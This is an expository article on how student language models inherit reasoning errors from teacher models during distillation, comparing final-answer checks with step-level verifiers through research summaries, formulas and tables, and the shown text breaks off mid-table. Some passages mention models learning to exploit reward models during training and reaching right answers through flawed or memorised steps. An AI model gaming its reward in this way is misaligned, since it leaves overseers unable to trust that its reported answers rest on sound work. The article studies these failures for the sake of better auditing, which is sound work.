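# Step-by-step checking and final-answer checking for reasoning errors a student model copies from its teacher

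## Distilled reasoning and the two ways to check it

Distillation trains one language model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to move the abilities of a large model into a smaller, cheaper one. When the teacher's output includes its reasoning, the student learns to reason the same way and can pick up the teacher's mistakes. An inherited error is a wrong step or rule that the student produces because it trained on a teacher that produces it.

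There are two ways to check a student's output for such errors. A final-answer check compares the end result with a known right answer. A step-level verifier, which may be a person, a program or another model, judges the individual steps. The two can give different results because bad reasoning sometimes leads to a right answer.

### Training on a teacher's traces

Many language models write out a chain of intermediate steps, called a trace, before giving a final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes a prompt template that has the model put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, so a program can easily separate the two.

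In the plainest form of distillation, the student learns to reproduce traces that the teacher has written. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, set out the usual procedure. The teacher gets a set of problems with known answers and writes a trace and an answer for each. The developer discards every trace whose answer differs from the known one. The student then trains on the rest, which means minimising

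−Σ log P(trace, answer | problem),

where P is the probability the student gives to the teacher's text and the sum runs over the traces that survived. Nothing in this formula depends on whether a step is true. If a surviving trace contains a false step, training makes that step more probable too.

The usual recipe already includes a final-answer check when the developer assembles the training data. Kajitsuka and colleagues say this check is meant to ensure the quality of the reasoning. However, *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a right answer does not make a trace safe to train on.

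Another drawback of fixed traces is that the student practises only on situations the teacher gets into. If the student later makes a slip the teacher never makes, nothing in its training covers what to do next. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) proposed on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own traces during training and the teacher's probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word) serve as the labels. *On-Policy Distillation*, a tutorial from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares learning from fixed traces to watching a grandmaster play chess, and the on-policy method to having a teacher grade each of the learner's own moves. The on-policy method also takes little compute. The tutorial cites the developers of the Qwen3 models, who used it to reach 74.4% on a competition mathematics test with 1,800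 hours of processor time, where reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had reached 67.6% with 17,920 hours.

In the tutorial's version, the penalty on a token is the logarithm of the probability the student gave it minus the logarithm of the probability the teacher gives it. Suppose the student starts a wrong step with a token it gave a 60% probability. The penalty is log 100, or about 4.6, if the teacher gives that token a probability of only 0.6%, and zero if the teacher also gives it 60%.

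The penalty therefore measures disagreement with the teacher, which is the same as error only where the teacher is right. In an example from Thinking Machines where the teacher was right, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and missed that they melt. The teacher, which solves this question correctly, heavily penalised the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. A teacher that also missed the melting would have had no reason to penalise those early tokens either. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that even a capable teacher can mislead when it has to continue from text in which the student has already gone wrong.

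### A rule that cancels digits

A teacher model might simplify fractions by striking out any digit that the numerator and denominator share. Given 16/64, it would strike the two 6s and write 1/4, which is correct. People do this too. In his foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), Doron Zeilberger retells a story from a probability course in an engineering faculty, where the answer to a problem was 16/64 and was reduced to 1/4 by the same cancellation.

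The rule has no justification, since a digit is not a factor. It works by coincidence, and one can say exactly when. Take a fraction with 10a + b on top and 10b + c below, so that b is the shared digit. Striking b leaves a/c, and this equals the original fraction only if

10ab = c(9a + b).

For 16/64, both sides equal 60. For 12/24, the left side is 20 and the right side is 44, and the rule gives 1/4 when the right answer is 1/2. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation*, an entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld, lists exactly four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators for which the rule works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, the last of which becomes 4/8.

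Suppose this teacher writes traces for a few hundred fractions and the developer follows the usual practice of discarding those with wrong answers. This filter removes every trace in which the teacher's rule fails, such as the one for 12/24, but keeps those for 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, where the same rule happens to give the right answer. A student trained on the remaining traces may memorise these four unusual fractions and do no harm, or it may learn to strike digits generally. The example cannot show which would happen, so the question has to be tested empirically.

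On-policy distillation preserves the teacher's errors in a different way. If the student simplifies 12/24 by cancelling the 2s, a teacher that makes the same mistake gives it almost no penalty, so the student keeps making it. The process doesn't use reference answers unless the developer adds a reward for correct answers.

### Checking the answer and checking the steps

The simplest final-answer check compares the model's answer with a reference answer as strings. DeepSeek required its model to put the answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a rule could extract it, and used test cases to check answers to programming problems. When no reference answer is available, a trained model can score the response instead. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes outcome reward models, which give one score to a whole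 response, from process reward models (PRMs), which score each step. A PRM's score may represent either the correctness of the step or the chance of still reaching the right answer from there. PRMs learn from step labels supplied by people or automatic procedures.

Step-level checks usually stop at the first wrong step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of error-finding in mathematics, numbers the steps from 0 and asks for the index of the earliest error, or −1 if there is none. A step can be wrong because of a bad calculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing condition. The test stops at the earliest error because it is unclear how to judge the steps after it. If a trace states x = 2 where x is really 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but give a wrong result, and graders could reasonably mark it either way. Even the first error can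 be hard to agree on. Zheng and colleagues employed annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, gave them reference solutions, and required three of up to five to agree, but still had to drop about 30% of the solutions.

The convention of reporting only the first wrong step can make inherited errors harder to find. A verifier that follows it doesn't count the wrong steps, and it can miss an error copied from the teacher if the student made its own mistake earlier in the solution.

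Applied to the digit-cancelling student, the two checks give these results:

| Problem | What the student writes | Final-answer check | Competent step-level verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/64 | Strike the 6s; answer 1/4 | Accepts, since 1/4 is right | Rejects the striking of the 6s |
| 12/24 | Strike the 2s; answer 1/4 | Rejects, since the answer is 1/2 | Rejects the striking of the 2s |

Both checks catch the error on 12/24, but the final-answer check doesn't show which step is wrong. On 16/64, the final-answer check passes the solution because the answer is right, even though one step is wrong.

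The table's results depend on the verifier being competent. A verifier that also treats digit-striking as legitimate would accept that step in both rows, and only the final-answer check would reject anything. A kind of error that teacher and verifier both tend to accept is a shared blind spot. Two rates describe how well any check performs: its miss rate, the share of wrong steps or traces it accepts, and its false-alarm rate, the share of sound ones it rejects. A shared blind spot raises the miss rate for the errors a student is likely to inherit, and an average over all kinds of error can hide that increase.

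### Where the two checks came from

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and a method for solving more of them correctly. A model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. A program labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and a second model, the verifier, learned to predict the label. On new problems, the verifier picked from 100 attempts the one it rated most likely to be correct. This improved results about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. Cobbe and colleagues also noted that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning and are still labelled correct.

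One question in the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback was how often a model reaches a right final answer through wrong steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Each version made 96 attempts at each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. For each version, people then looked for wrong steps in the solutions to 200 problems with right final answers.

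| What the model trained on | What chose the answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own traces, if the answer was right | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own traces, if the answer was right | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
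| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Its own traces, as picked by an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then its own traces as picked by an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then its own steps as picked by a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The main result is in the top two rows. The two models have nearly equal final-answer accuracy, but the one trained only on outcomes reaches a right answer through wrong reasoning almost twice as often. In one trace, it calculated that a man uses 6 face masks a day, then stated that "there are 2 days in a day", and still gave the correct answer of 12 masks for two days.

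The percentages are rough. The 19.8% figure falls to 7.9% if both raters must agree that a step is wrong, and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough. The 11.4% figure ranges from 4.8% to 18.0% in the same way. Because the ranges overlap, the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

These models did not learn from a separate teacher, so the figures are not rates of inherited error. But the procedure behind the top row is close to ordinary distillation. An earlier version of the model acts as the teacher and writes traces, a filter keeps those with right answers, and the model trains on them. The result shows that such a filter lets wrong steps through, even on easy problems. Zheng and colleagues later found wrong steps in 3.5% of right-answer solutions on GSM8K and in 51.8% on their hardest, olympiad-level set.

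The table also shows that choosing with an outcome reward model, which is trained only on final answers, surprisingly cut hidden errors from 11.4% to 4.4%, nearly as far as choosing with a PRM did. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome model's predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They guess that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that the result may be particular to mathematics of this kind, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. Still, a trained outcome model may be checking more than the final answer, unlike a string comparison.

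Large-scale step labeling followed in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, published at a conference the next year (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024). People marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, stopping at the first incorrect one. A PRM trained on these labels chose among 1,860 attempts at each problem in a harder set, MATH, and picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. The two reward models had trained on different data, but smaller experiments with matched data also favored the PRM. These scores count only right final answers, so they don't penalize a PRM for picking a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step. The result is therefore narrower than the claim people often cite it for, that checking steps beats checking answers.

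Some developers have since gone back to final-answer checking. DeepSeek trained its R1 models on mathematics, code and logic with rewards for a right answer and a correct format. It did not use outcome or process reward models for these tasks because, in its experience, models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this approach as placing no constraint on the reasoning process. DeepSeek then released smaller models distilled from R1, a teacher whose reward in mathematics did not depend on whether its steps were sound.

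### Errors that never change the answer

How much the choice of check matters depends on how an inherited error affects the final answer. Some errors always change it. For example, a teacher that reduces fractions correctly but then writes them upside down will turn 16/64 into 4/1, and a student that copies this error will fail every such question. A final-answer check is enough to reveal the error, and step-by-step checking mainly helps locate it.

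How often digit-cancelling gives a wrong answer depends on the questions. The student fails on almost all fractions in a broad range of two-digit fractions with a shared digit, but it scores 100% on a test made up of 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A narrow test could accidentally have the same effect for another faulty rule if the cases where it gives the right answer are less well known.

Some errors never change the answer. Suppose the teacher correctly reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by dividing both numbers by 16, but adds that reducing a fraction makes it a smaller number. The remark is false, but the calculation doesn't use it. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports that a trace on a medical question can wrongly exclude something and still reach the right option. A final-answer check misses every such error, however many test questions of the same type it uses. Only the step-level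 verifier might find the error, and its chance of doing so depends on whether it would have made the same false remark.

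## Establish which errors came from the teacher

Finding a wrong step in a student's trace does not show where it came from. The student may have copied it from the teacher, made the same mistake before distillation began, or learned to write like the teacher without learning the facts that made the teacher's writing correct. The repair depends on the origin, because replacing the teacher can stop a copied error but won't help a student that failed to learn facts the teacher already had.

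### Errors the teacher never made

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the teacher's style from its knowledge. The "facts" were entries in tables of random digits, so a model could not work out an entry it had not memorised. The student first learned 20 tables and practised chaining lookups, using the result of each lookup in the next. The teacher started as a copy of this student and then learned five more tables. During on-policy distillation, the student wrote out chains that used the new tables, and the teacher scored every token.

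Across four models, the students answered 13.1% of single lookups in the new tables correctly, and 0.5% of the seven-step chains. Tang and Yang inspected one student's traces. The format never broke, and each step passed its result to the next, but most of the values were wrong, such as 0135 where the table gives 8135. This student's teacher had answered single lookups in the same tables perfectly, so the student had not copied the wrong values. Someone who saw only the traces might well think it had, because they closely resemble the teacher's.

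A student can also make errors in ordinary reasoning that it didn't copy from its teacher. In the medical study *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, the teacher made fewer errors than its student, so copying is unlikely to explain all of the student's errors.

### What to compare

To measure how much of an error is inherited, one has to estimate how often the student would make it if the teacher did not. The most direct way is to train a second copy of the student on a clean teacher, meaning one that is as similar as possible but does not make the error, and subtract:

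inherited part = error rate with the original teacher − error rate with the clean teacher.

Suppose a student strikes out shared digits in 30% of its traces after distillation, and an identical student distilled from a clean teacher does so in 4%. The teacher then accounts for 26 of the 30 percentage points. Measuring the student's rate before distillation and the teacher's own rate also helps explain the pattern.

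| Origin of the wrong step | Student before training | Teacher | Student after training | Student of a clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the teacher | Rare | Common | Common | Rare |
| Already in the student | Common | Either | Common | Common, unless training corrects it |
| Teacher's style without its knowledge | Varies | Rare | Common | Common |

None of the easier comparisons is enough on its own to show that an error came from the teacher. An error that appears only after training could be copied, or it could come from imitating a style. An error that the teacher and student share could come from similar text that both learned from before distillation, or from a problem that makes the mistake likely.

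The comparison with a clean teacher is only fair if both students train on the same questions. *Imprinting* (2026) studied whether students pick up a teacher's general behaviour, such as its readiness to accept harmful requests. It started from 16,364 science and technology questions and kept only those that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once. Each student then trained on one teacher's correct answers to these questions. The same design would also work for reasoning errors, since a trace with a right answer can still contain the teacher's wrong step.

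A clean teacher is often unavailable. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) developed a method that needs only the teacher and the student before and after distillation. They take a trace written by the distilled student and calculate how probable each sentence is under all three models, averaging over tokens so that long sentences are not at a disadvantage. If the three probabilities nearly agree, the sentence counts as shared. Otherwise, it counts as the teacher's if the teacher's probability exceeds the original student's by more than a threshold, and as the student's if the reverse is true. The remaining sentences are about equally probable under the teacher and the original student, and distillation usually made them more probable.

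Liu and colleagues traced sentences without checking them for errors. In the smaller models they studied, the teacher's sentences were more common in right answers than in wrong ones. An auditor could still apply the method to steps that a checker has found to be false. A "teacher" label would suggest that an error came from the teacher but would not prove it, because the probabilities depend on the exact wording and on the text before the sentence. A teacher that would never begin a certain bad argument may assign a fairly high probability to its next sentence once the student has begun it.

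### Planting an error in the teacher

An experimenter who plants the error knows what to look for and how often the teacher makes it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ErrOPD* with a simple formatting task. A model receives eight products or reviews, each with an ID, and returns a list with a score for each one. Li and colleagues trained teachers on lists, about a fifth of which stopped after the seventh item. These teachers then made the same error in 19% to 22% of their outputs. Before distillation, the students made it at most once in 808 outputs.

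The main experiment compares two training objectives. In both, the student writes the text, and training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Write π_T(v) for the probability that the teacher gives to v as the next token, and π_S(v) for the student's. Then, summing over every possible token v,

forward KL = Σ π_T(v) [log π_T(v) − log π_S(v)]

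reverse KL = Σ π_S(v) [log π_S(v) − log π_T(v)].

Forward and reverse KL are both zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. Forward KL weights the differences by the teacher's probabilities, so it is large when the student gives low probability to text the teacher often writes. Reverse KL weights them by the student's probabilities and is large when the student often writes text that is unlikely under the teacher. Ordinary training on a teacher's traces amounts to minimizing forward KL on text that the teacher wrote. The on-policy method in the Thinking Machines tutorial uses reverse KL.

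Li and colleagues trained each student for 42 steps, where each step updates the model once on 128 prompts, and repeated each run five times. For reference, they also fine-tuned students on text the teacher wrote. The table shows the percentage of the teacher's and the fine-tuned student's outputs that close the list early. For the two on-policy objectives, it shows the rise in that percentage, in percentage points.

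| Student | Teacher | Fine-tuned on teacher's text | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 19.4 | 19.8 | +13.4 | under +0.05 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 21.8 | 19.2 | +19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 22.0 | 20.5 | +19.7 | under +0.05 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 22.0 | 23.2 | +16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 22.0 | 22.6 | +14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 20.8 | 20.0 | +23.4 | 0 |

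Fine-tuned students made the error about as often as the teacher. Forward KL added 13 to 23 points, and reverse KL added less than 0.05 in every case. The fine-tuned students had a different starting point and trained for 71 steps, so their results are not exactly comparable with the others. When Li and colleagues matched the starting point, number of steps and learning rate for the Qwen3 student, fine-tuning still added 10.1 points.

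The students learned from reverse KL, mainly by moving towards the teacher in the scores they gave to the items. Their decision to close the list barely changed.

Other planted errors gave similar results. One teacher repeated an ID in the middle of the list. Another wrote SQL database queries and sometimes requested two rows when the correct number was one. Such a query still runs but can return a wrong answer, so this is the closest error in the study to an error of content. The teacher made it in 12.9% of the outputs where the choice arose. Training with forward KL brought the student's rate to 13.5% when every training prompt contained the choice, and training with reverse KL produced no such error in 1,700 outputs.

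Searching for the teacher's exact wording can miss copied errors. In a further test, the teacher sometimes replaced a real ID with one particular invented string. After forward-KL training, the student departed from the real IDs in 12.3% of its outputs but never wrote the teacher's string. It had learned to replace real IDs, but it filled in something of its own.

### Why a rare error moves slowly under reverse KL

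In reverse-KL training, each token the student writes receives the score

log π_T − log π_S,

which is the penalty from the Thinking Machines tutorial with its sign reversed. A positive score makes the token more likely in future. Suppose the teacher makes an error 20% of the time and the student 0.07% of the time. Whenever the student does make the error, the score is log(0.2/0.0007), or about 5.7, which is a strong push in the wrong direction. But this happens only 7 times in every 10,000 visits to the decision.

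The effect is easiest to see for a choice between an error and one correct alternative. Let p be the student's probability of the error and q the teacher's. The log-odds of the error, log(p/(1 − p)), then start to move at a speed proportional to

reverse KL: p(1 − p) [log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p))]

forward KL: q − p.

With p = 0.0007 and q = 0.2, these come to about 0.004 and 0.2, so forward KL pushes nearly 50 times harder. Because the first expression includes the factor p, reverse KL gives little training on a choice the student rarely makes, however often the teacher makes it. Both expressions are zero when p = q, so reverse KL also ends with a student that errs as often as its teacher, but it gets there more slowly when the student starts with a low error rate.

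Li and colleagues tested this explanation by enlarging the reverse-KL update only at the decision where the error occurs and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. Once this update was as large as the forward-KL update, the error transferred in every run, for both a Qwen3 and a Llama student. For Qwen3, tripling the update was enough to add 7 points within 42 steps, so the protection is fragile.

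The formula does not correctly predict how fast students acquire the error. It predicts a rise of 1.7 points for the Qwen3 student in 42 steps, but Li and colleagues saw no rise. It also predicts that no run would acquire the error in 210 steps, but some did. One likely reason is that all of a model's decisions share the same parameters, so training on one decision also shifts others.

Tang and Yang found a similar contrast for facts. When they replaced reverse KL with forward KL, correct lookups in the new tables rose from 11.0% to 54.1% for one model and from 33.0% to 94.1% for another. The property of reverse KL that keeps a student from copying its teacher's unfamiliar errors also seems to keep it from learning the teacher's unfamiliar knowledge. An auditor should therefore expect more copied errors after forward-KL training or plain fine-tuning, and more well-formatted steps with wrong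 facts after reverse-KL training.

### When reverse KL does pass errors on

When Li and colleagues extended training from 42 to 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs picked up the early closing and ended with error rates of 17% to 20%, about the teacher's rate. The other five stayed at or below one error in 800 outputs. On the same task, two of eight Olmo 3 runs and one of 24 Llama runs also rose to about the teacher's rate. The runs within each group differed only by chance, so a clean result from one run is weak evidence that the next will be clean.

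Errors transfer much faster if the student already makes them, even very rarely. When a Qwen3 student closed the list early in 0.11% of its outputs before distillation, that rate rose by 11.7 percentage points within 42 steps, but when it started at 0.05%, the rate rose by only 1.0. For a Qwen3.5 student, the threshold for fast transfer was higher, between 0.09% and 0.33%. An error can therefore come mostly from the teacher even if the student made it before distillation, as when its rate rises from one in a thousand outputs to one in eight. An auditor should compare the rates before and after distillation, not just check whether the student ever made the error before.

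Training can also correct one error while introducing another. Li and colleagues prepared a student that often ran past the end of the list and never closed it early. Reverse-KL training with the flawed teacher fixed the overrun but raised early closing by 9.0 points. A clean teacher fixed the overrun just as completely and raised early closing by less than 0.1 points, so the increase came from the flawed teacher and was not a side effect of learning to stop sooner.

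How far these results apply to mathematical reasoning is uncertain. The planted errors concern output format and SQL, and each depends on a single token. A false rule such as digit-cancelling would affect many tokens in many problems, and *ErrOPD* does not establish how fast it would spread. The one mathematics experiment used about 57 times the training budget and tracked the teacher's characteristic phrases rather than its errors. Reverse-KL students adopted most of these phrases, including ones that had not appeared in 1,024 of their outputs before training. The 42-step result may therefore not hold in a full-scale run.

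### Sample the outputs, and sample enough of them

Evaluators often run a model with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If a student has a 20% chance of making an error at some point and an 80% chance of continuing correctly, greedy decoding never produces the error. Users who sample randomly will get it in one output out of five.

In *ErrOPD*, 99.7% of the Qwen3 student's greedy outputs were valid after forward-KL training, even though about 13% of its sampled outputs contained the teacher's error. Greedy validity fell by a few points for Llama and Olmo 3, so greedy outputs sometimes hint at the problem. Li and colleagues recommend auditing distilled students on sampled outputs as well as greedy ones.

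The number of outputs to sample follows from the error's frequency. If an error occurs in a share f of outputs, independently each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in n outputs is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Setting this to at least 95% gives

n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − f).

| How often the student makes the error | Outputs needed to see it at least once with 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
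| 1% | 299 |

These numbers are minimums, and they count only outputs in which the error could occur. In the SQL experiment, only about one in eight training prompts involved the number of rows. With that mix, finding a 1% error would take around 2,400 outputs. Repeated samples from a few prompts are also less informative than the same number from different prompts, because an error may depend on the prompt. The calculation also assumes that the check detects every instance of the error. If it misses half of them, finding a 1% error takes 598 outputs.

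Finding no error in 299 suitable outputs suggests that the rate is below about 1%, not that it is zero. A 1% limit may be too high for testing the student before distillation, because reverse KL spread the error in the Qwen3 student from a starting rate of only 0.11%. At that rate, it takes 2,722 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, and a sample of 800 has a 41% chance of missing it.

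### Agreement with a teacher that is wrong

Most distillation runs track how closely the student matches the teacher. If the teacher is imperfect, the student can match it more closely while getting worse. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, call this teacher hacking. To detect it, they used one language model as an oracle whose outputs counted as the truth, trained a teacher on the oracle's outputs, and trained a student on the teacher's.

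When the student trained for many passes over a fixed set of the teacher's texts, its distance from the teacher kept shrinking, but its distance from the oracle shrank at first and then grew. This later growth did not occur when the teacher or the student wrote new texts throughout training, or when the student made only one to three passes over a fixed set. For sets of the same size, having fewer distinct prompts made the problem worse.

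Teacher hacking is not quite the same as inheriting a particular error, because Tiapkin and colleagues measured distances between whole distributions of text and did not count wrong steps. Still, their result shows why a falling distillation loss is poor evidence that a student is free of its teacher's faults. They also found a warning sign that can be checked without an oracle. When the student trained on new texts, its distance to the teacher fell along a straight line on a log-log plot, but with a fixed set it departed from that line as hacking began.

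In on-policy training, the student and teacher can agree more without the student reasoning any better. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes students that start repeating themselves. The teacher predicts each next token from the student's text, so after enough repetitions it also assigns high probability to more repetition. Sixteen repetitions cut the measured divergence by a factor of 63 without any improvement in reasoning. The teacher's likelihoods can mislead even on normal text. On some tasks in *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026), teachers gave a trace with a wrong answer a higher likelihood than one with a right answer more than half the time. This is a problem for using the log-ratio score as a checker.

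Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, worked out the limiting case mathematically, for small neural networks and not language models. The true answer depends on a factor that the teacher cannot represent. Write t₀ for the true output, t for the teacher's and s for the student's, and define

imitation error = ½ E[(t − s)²]

true error = ½ E[(t₀ − s)²],

where E is the average over inputs. Hara and Hino prove that making the missing factor more important leaves the whole course of training and the imitation error exactly as they were, while the true error rises. The reason is simple: the factor never enters the teacher's output, so nothing in the training signal changes. If the student imitates the teacher perfectly, the gap between the two errors equals the teacher's own error.

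The gap also helps decide what to fix. A low imitation error with a high true error suggests that the errors came from the teacher, and in this model a larger student hardly narrows the gap. If the imitation error is high and the gap is small, the student probably lacks the capacity to learn from the teacher. Calculating the gap requires true answers from a source other than the teacher, such as reference solutions or an independent check of the steps.

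## What a final-answer check catches and what it misses

A final-answer check reveals an inherited error only when the error changes the answer, so its reliability depends on the test questions. Varied questions quickly expose the student that strikes out shared digits. It fails all but four of the 360 proper fractions, or about 99%, that have a two-digit numerator and denominator, no zeros, and a numerator whose second digit is the denominator's first.

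Other errors rarely change the answer. Let r be the share of traces in which the student makes the error, and d the share of those traces in which the error changes the answer. The sample-size formula for rare errors applies, with rd as the frequency. If r is 20% and d is 99%, 14 questions give a 95% chance of at least one wrong answer caused by the error. If d is only 5%, the same chance requires 299 questions.

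Even when the inherited error produces a wrong answer, it can be hard to distinguish from the student's other mistakes. A student that already fails 24% of questions for other reasons may fail 25% with the inherited error. If it were compared with a student whose teacher lacked the error, each student would have to answer about 14,000 questions before a difference of one percentage point exceeded the usual 95% margin of error. Varied questions therefore work well for exposing a rule that is usually wrong, but they do little to expose an error that seldom affects the answer.

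### How a wrong step can leave the answer right

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies flawed solutions that reached the right answer, all from a 4-billion-parameter model. The model was trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. It did not learn from a teacher's traces, so the counts are not evidence about inherited errors, but they show how wrong steps get past an answer check.

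| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero; the solution happens to be x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares a rule for all n, which happens to be true | 21 |
| Miracle steps | After confused working, suddenly writes the correct x = 1003 | 21 |
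| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 when x is 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

A tester can expose several of these errors by changing the question. If an equation has a root at zero, a student that divides by x without checking whether x is zero will lose that root. Asking for x instead of its absolute value reveals a wrong sign. This only works if the tester already suspects the error or happens to include the right variation.

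Miracle steps may have a different cause. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorized some answers. When they made it answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most probable answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. This evidence is only a correlation, but if they are right, new questions with unpublished answers should make miracle steps rarer.

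How common such solutions are depends partly on what counts as a flaw. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, let their annotators disregard minor errors that did not affect the answer, while Mang and colleagues put those errors in a separate category. The stricter count is more useful for finding inherited errors, because an error that doesn't affect the answer to one question may affect the answer to another.

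### Harder problems weaken the link

A right answer is better evidence of sound steps on some problems than on others. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measured this with iGSM, a set of computer-generated grade-school word problems. The generator records which quantities each calculation needs, so a program can check every step. A trace is valid if it defines each name before using it, uses the right inputs, does the arithmetic correctly and ends with the requested quantity.

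Puduppully and colleagues trained a small, 124-million-parameter model from scratch on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. They then tested it on longer problems, using 4,096 of each length.

| Operations in the problem | Right answers | Share of right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
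| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The training traces contained no errors, so the model did not inherit these errors from them. The table shows how many invalid traces an answer check accepts, and that number grows quickly once the problems are longer than those in training. An auditor who finds that correct answers come with sound steps on easy questions cannot assume the same for hard ones.

The 31.6% needs some unpacking. Of the 750 invalid traces behind it, 352 did not follow the required format well enough for the program to read them. Another 377 had a step that used the wrong input, which is closer to an ordinary reasoning error. The answer survived these wrong inputs in four ways:

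| What happened to the wrong input | Traces |
|---|---|
| It had the same value as the right one, or gave the same result | 234 |
| A later step multiplied the wrong value by zero | 119 |
| The wrong value affected later steps, but the answer still matched | 20 |
| No later step used the wrong value | 4 |

Zeros are unusually common in iGSM because its arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. About 15% of the problems have an answer of zero. The exact rates therefore won't carry over to ordinary mathematics, where a wrong value is less likely to be multiplied by zero and so have no effect on the answer.

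### Students that train on invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on deliberately damaged traces followed by right answers. This is closer to having a faulty teacher, although a program supplied the traces. In one version, they shuffled the words and symbols in the first part of each trace until it was unreadable. In another, they attached a trace from an unrelated problem. The models reproduced the damage so closely that none of the traces they generated passed the program's check.

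| Training traces | Right answers, up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From an unrelated problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None, only the answer | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

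An answer check would not distinguish the first two rows at any length, even though every trace in the second row begins with gibberish. It catches the unrelated traces only on longer problems. On problems of up to four operations, the model that wrote about a different problem still got almost every answer right. It was no better than a model trained without traces, which suggests that it worked out the easy answers internally, without help from the text.

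The faulty traces in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) look normal, unlike shuffled words, which a reader can easily spot. The tasks are questions about a given text. Each trace first names the type of question, then quotes the fact needed to answer it. For the faulty version, Bhambri and colleagues chose a wrong type and a wrong fact but kept the right answer. The table compares students trained on the two versions, and its last two columns show how often the students named the question type correctly.

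| Test | Student | Right answers: correct traces | Right answers: wrong traces | Right type: correct traces | Right type: wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA (events in time) | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 52.9% | 63.9% | 47.1% | 20.4% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 39.6% | 45.6% | 39.1% | 18.8% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 82.0% | 79.3% | 60.0% | 21.6% |
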